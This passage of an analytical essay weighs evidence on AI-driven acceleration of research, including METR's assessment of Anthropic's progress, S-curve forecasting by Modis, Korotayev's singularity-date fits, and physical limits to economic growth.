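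This would remove most of the delay in the model, but the evidence for it is indirect. The blog relies on the rapid growth of METR's time horizon, which comes from software and research tasks, and assumes that progress in physical work will follow. Getting better at programming doesn't make AI better at climbing into a roof space, although the methods that improved its programming may also improve its physical skills.

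Theory also doesn't settle how long people will remain weak links. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve by learning from data. If the value of extra data doesn't fall too quickly, machines get better at the next task in line about as fast as at the tasks they already do. Automation then spreads to almost the whole economy in the long run, even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The model doesn't predict when this will happen. Jones and Tonetti also expect an explosion if machines eventually take over every task, so the dispute is mainly about how quickly machines will take over the last ones.

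### What has happened so far

AI research seems to have sped up already. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used the company's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving. On well-specified tasks, the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI, but outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

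Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met if the company either observes that AI has accelerated progress or expects that it will. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little independent evidence of acceleration.

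Other measurements show AI doing more of the work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 35% faster. So if research is twice as fast, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still direct.

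One doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Leading AI companies have also been adding staff and chips, and help from AI could raise the pace once without raising it further. The evidence would be much stronger if the pace kept rising while the number of people and chips stayed the same, but no company is likely to run that experiment voluntarily. A second doubling that took less time than the first would also be evidence, though weaker.

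So far, the wider economy shows little of this. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI, not from using it. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which about nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

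We would expect fast progress in AI research and slow growth elsewhere if the acceleration were narrow, or if weak links held back growth. But we would also expect much the same pattern in the early stages of a broader acceleration.

### A century of progress in a decade

A very large acceleration doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Their main reason is that the amount of research AI can do grows many times faster than the number of human researchers, which grows by a few per cent a year.

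Suppose that human researchers do 100 units of research a year and this grows by 4% annually, while AI does 1 unit and this triples annually. Total research grows by 6% in the first year, 19% in the third, 84% in the fifth and 135% in the sixth. Human and AI research each keep growing at a constant rate, but the total accelerates because the faster-growing part comes to make up most of it, as in the change from farming to industry.

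Jones's equation gives a rough idea of how much research it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years. If technology normally improves by 2% a year, λ is 1 and β is 2, research effort would have to almost double every year and end the decade about 900 times as large as it began. The number of human researchers could never grow that fast. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so AI research could grow fast enough for as long as that continued.

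In this case, if research effort kept doubling every year, the growth rate of technology would level off at about 40% a year, and technology would not reach infinity. This new growth mode would be about twenty times as fast as the old one, and the changeover would take several years.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from research to technology. AI could produce hundreds of times as many designs for drugs or materials without making clinical trials or chemical tests any faster. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, normal growth is the same, but research effort has to rise about 27,000-fold instead of 900-fold because extra researchers add less. A century of progress in a decade is therefore more plausible in software and mathematics than in fields that depend on slow experiments, unless robots can run many more of those experiments at once.

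Even a tenfold speedup in progress would be hard to manage. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the first atomic bombs. At ten times the speed, governments would have had about eight months.

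## Will acceleration continue or turn into slowing?

If AI fits a century of progress into ten years, the following ten could be faster still or much slower. Growth with a ceiling has to slow down eventually. The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has this equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Technology's proportional growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where A is the level of technology, K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when A is far below the ceiling. The rate is 99% of k when technology reaches 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10%, and half at 50%.

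Early data therefore provide very little information about the ceiling. All the technologies in this table start at level 1 and grow by about 2% a year at first.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 6.95 |
| 200 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 35.5 |
| 300 | 403 | 388 | 80 |
| 400 | 2,981 | 2,297 | 97 |

One ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other, but after a century the two levels differ by only 6%. Yearly gains peak when the level reaches half its ceiling, in year 230 under the lower ceiling and in year 461 under the higher one.

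### Are all growth curves S-curves?

Modis argues that natural growth always follows S-curves, so Kurzweil's singularity can't happen. He thinks that once an exponential trend has serious effects on society, it can grow at most 14-fold more, which he considers too little to be alarming.

Modis's curves for world population show how hard it is to find a ceiling. The curve he fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion, while the one he fitted to the years 0 to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion in about 2700. He puts the uncertainty in the second ceiling at up to 75% either way, but that ceiling is more than 170 times as high as the first. His error range assumes that population follows a single S-curve, which is the main thing in doubt.

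S-curve forecasts can work once growth has visibly started to bend. Modis fitted a curve to US deaths from AIDS up to 1988, when the disease caused roughly 1% of all deaths. The curve levelled off at 2.3% in the 1990s, while other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. Growth did stop in about 1995, near the predicted level. His forecasts about technology and the economy have done worse:

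- Modis expected internet use outside the US and the EU to level off at 33% of the population and then grow slowly for about a decade. That would have kept the world figure below 40%, but by 2024 more than two thirds of people were online.
- He expected the growth of US output to slow progressively from 2013. It has since averaged more than 2% a year, and the yearly gains have become larger.
- In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise at most eightfold more. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion that year. By 2024, each of the two pieces of silicon in its Blackwell chip had 104 billion, a 15-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have produced a 64-fold increase, so Modis was right about the slowdown but set the ceiling too low.

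### Can S-curves add up to continued growth?

Kurzweil accepts that each computing paradigm follows an S-curve, but expects a new paradigm to take over each time one levels off. Modis answers that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

Progress could keep accelerating or start to slow, and knowing that each technology follows an S-curve isn't enough to tell which. Suppose a new technology takes over every 20 years. If each one multiplies performance by ten before it levels off, performance grows exponentially for as long as the series continues. If each adds the same amount as the last, growth is linear. If each adds half as much as the last, growth slows, and the total gain never exceeds twice what the first technology added.

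Modis gives two examples of a larger S-curve. The discovery of the stable chemical elements came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways came in three waves. Both had a limit from the start, set by the number of stable elements and the size of Italy. Computing also has physical limits, but nobody has shown that it is close to them.

Modis also suggests a way to tell when the larger curve is nearly complete. In his model, each step lasts longest around the middle of the larger curve, and steps get shorter towards the end. If products change three times as often as they used to, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where XP had lasted longest and its successors about half as long. From this he expected the growth of Windows to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years before the next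 version came out, longer than XP had.

A further problem with this method is that Kurzweil also expects acceleration to shorten the intervals between new products. If each product improves on the last by as much as before, shorter intervals mean faster progress. Progress is running out only if the improvements are shrinking too, and a count of new products can't distinguish between the two cases because it doesn't measure the size of the improvements.

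### Milestones since the Big Bang

The most ambitious charts of acceleration use lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology. Kurzweil based one of his on a list by Modis, who had collected 15 timelines from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist. Modis grouped their 302 events into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He admits that only 12 of the timelines were independent, that one consisted of his own guesses, and that another came from a biology professor's class assignment.

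To measure change from the list, Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years is therefore counted as introducing twice as much change as one followed by a gap of 100, and the acceleration on his chart comes only from the gaps getting shorter.

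An exponential and an S-curve both fit Modis's data but give very different forecasts. The exponential puts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon afterwards. On the S-curve, the change per milestone peaks in the mid-1990s, and the next two milestones arrive in 2033 and 2078. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone and took this as support for the S-curve. Advanced AI may now count as a milestone. If so, it arrived later than the exponential predicted for the next milestone, but earlier than the S-curve predicted.

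Modis also raises the most serious objection to his own list, that people remember recent events better. Someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would agree in a thousand years. Suppose a historian picks one event from the last 50 years, one from the 50 years before that, one from the previous 100, one from the previous 200, and so on. The gaps between events will shrink towards the present even if important events have always happened at the same rate.

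Reference books show a similar imbalance. In *This Can't Go On*, the essayist Holden Karnofsky notes that Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery starts in 4 million BC but spends 553 of its 654 pages on the period after 1500. He accepts that such books may favour the recent past, but thinks the overall picture is right, partly because economic growth follows the same pattern. This is a fair defence for recent centuries, but it doesn't help with the older milestones, such as the first flowering plants.

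### Korotayev's singular dates

The scholar Andrey Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, shows that Modis's milestones fit a hyperbola almost perfectly:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29, one per century around 1829, and infinitely many per year in 2029. Korotayev then fitted the same kind of curve to a list by the physicist Alexander Panov and got a singular date of 2027. Panov's list has 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Both fits have an R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, of about 0.999.

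The 2 in the formula is what we get if each gap between milestones is half as long as the one before. If the current gap is g years, the time left until the singular date is g + g/2 + g/4 + … = 2g, so the number of milestones per year, 1/g, is 2 divided by the time left. This rate doubles with each milestone, so its growth is exponential if we count by milestones but hyperbolic if we count by years. Kurzweil called this pattern exponential, and Korotayev is right that its singular date makes it hyperbolic in time.

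Korotayev had "serious doubts" about Modis's and Panov's lists of milestones until he saw how similar the fitted curves were. Modis used English-language sources and Panov mostly Russian ones, and only one milestone has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev concludes that a simple law governs the whole history of life and civilization. But if lists of such different events produce the same curve, the curve may come from the way people make lists. The separate sources rule out copying, but both men may have divided the recent past more finely than the distant past.

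The high R² adds little evidence. Both quantities in the fit come from the same dates, which range from billions of years ago to a few years ago. If we picked a similar number of dates at random on a logarithmic scale over this range, the same method would usually give an R² above 0.95.

The dates also vary with the author and the method. Panov's own calculation gave 2004, and a similar one by Sergey Grinchenko gave 1981. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated 1921 in one version and 2025 in another. Several of these dates fall shortly after the end of the record, as we would expect if recent events are over-represented. Korotayev's formula for Modis's list implies about five new milestones between 2000 and the end of 2026, each comparable to farming or the steam engine, but it is hard to think of candidates other than AI.

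Korotayev reads the singular date as a sign of an inflection, after which progress slows in the long run, and doesn't expect anything to become infinite. He thinks the slowdown began decades before that date. His main example is world population, and he puts the turning point at 1973 for both population and world output.

Growth has to leave a hyperbola before the singular date, but it doesn't have to slow down when it does. It could settle into a fast exponential first, as in Ord's phases of an explosion, and yearly gains would then keep rising. The fall in birth rates that slowed population growth doesn't by itself slow the arrival of new technology. The case for an inflection in technology therefore depends on direct evidence of slowing, which the hyperbola can't provide.

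### How far away are the physical limits?

Physics can supply a ceiling without anyone having to fit a curve. Karnofsky bases his version on an earlier argument by Hanson. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, then after 8,200 years it will have grown by a factor of:

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, because even light takes longer. Every atom would therefore have to support at least three economies the size of today's. Faster growth would reach this limit much sooner, within about 250 years if the economy doubled every year and within about 20 years if it doubled every month.

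In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that value doesn't depend on the number of atoms. He imagines a universe with one person and a virtual reality machine that grants every wish. If this person finds virtual reality as good as the real thing, Caplan asks why we shouldn't call their standard of living infinite.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies by imagining the best future he can. He supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would exceed this in about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky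 concedes that this doesn't prove such growth impossible. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) go further in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, arguing that the physics of information makes value finite even in a very broad sense, unless present physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

Another objection, from the forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, is that the real limit is information rather than atoms, since a radio broadcast of an opera has value but doesn't use up atoms. But physics also limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. One commenter calculated that information growing by 2% a year from a single bit would reach the Earth's limit in 8,720 years. Another gave a figure of 12,395 years for the galaxy. Information isn't the same as economic value, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, even a much higher ceiling would prolong growth surprisingly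 little, because anything growing by 2% a year grows tenfold every 116 years. If Karnofsky's ceiling were a billion billion times too low, growth could continue for only about 2,100 years longer.

Energy use would reach its limits sooner. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy calculates that if it kept growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, then in just over 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in about 1,300 years the Sun's entire output. Nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat, so even with a new energy source used on Earth, the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water at about the time energy use passed the first limit.

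The economy could in principle keep growing after energy use levels off, because the energy needed per dollar of output has been falling by about 1% a year. Murphy doubts this could last. If physical goods make up half of an economy and stop growing while total output still grows tenfold per century, their share falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would become almost free, even though everyone needs them and nobody could produce more. In effect, Murphy treats physical goods as a weak link. The argument is convincing for an economy confined to the Earth, but it is harder to say when the limit would bind, since that depends on how far other goods can replace physical ones.

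These limits rule out endless exponential growth, but growth could still accelerate a lot before reaching them. Energy use could grow a hundredfold and still be only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Karnofsky considers three possible futures, in which growth fades, accelerates until it meets a limit, or ends in a catastrophe. Since growth at today's rate can't last more than about 82 centuries, he thinks this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time.

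### The moment of fastest change

If progress speeds up but has a ceiling, its yearly gains must peak at some point, because gains that never fell would eventually add up to more than any ceiling. There can be several peaks if one S-curve follows another. Each peak is a special point, even if progress passes no threshold there and nobody notices anything unusual at the time.

The date of this point depends on what we measure. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, but the number of people added each year peaked around 1990.

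Yudkowsky's complaint that this kind of singularity is only a definition is fair to the extent that a ceiling alone guarantees a peak. The definition would cover both a peak in 1973 with growth of a few per cent a year and a peak in 2100 with output doubling every month. A claim about the inflection becomes informative once it includes a date or a maximum speed, along with a reason.

Finding the date when acceleration turns into slowing would be very difficult from the growth record alone. Suppose technology follows a logistic curve and starts out growing by 2% a year. At 10% of the ceiling, its growth rate has fallen to 1.8%. If growth varies randomly by about two percentage points from year to year, it would take roughly 400 years of data at each rate to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. But the curve gets from 10% of its ceiling to the halfway point, where yearly gains peak,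 in about 110 years, long before there would be enough data.

To predict when yearly gains will peak, forecasters need to know the ceiling from something other than past growth and have reason to think that no successor will raise it. Lighting nearly meets both conditions. Murphy reports that LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for producing white light, which applies to any kind of lamp. If LED efficiency follows a logistic curve up to that limit, yearly gains will peak once it has improved by about another 50%. Nobody has a comparable figure for technology as a whole.
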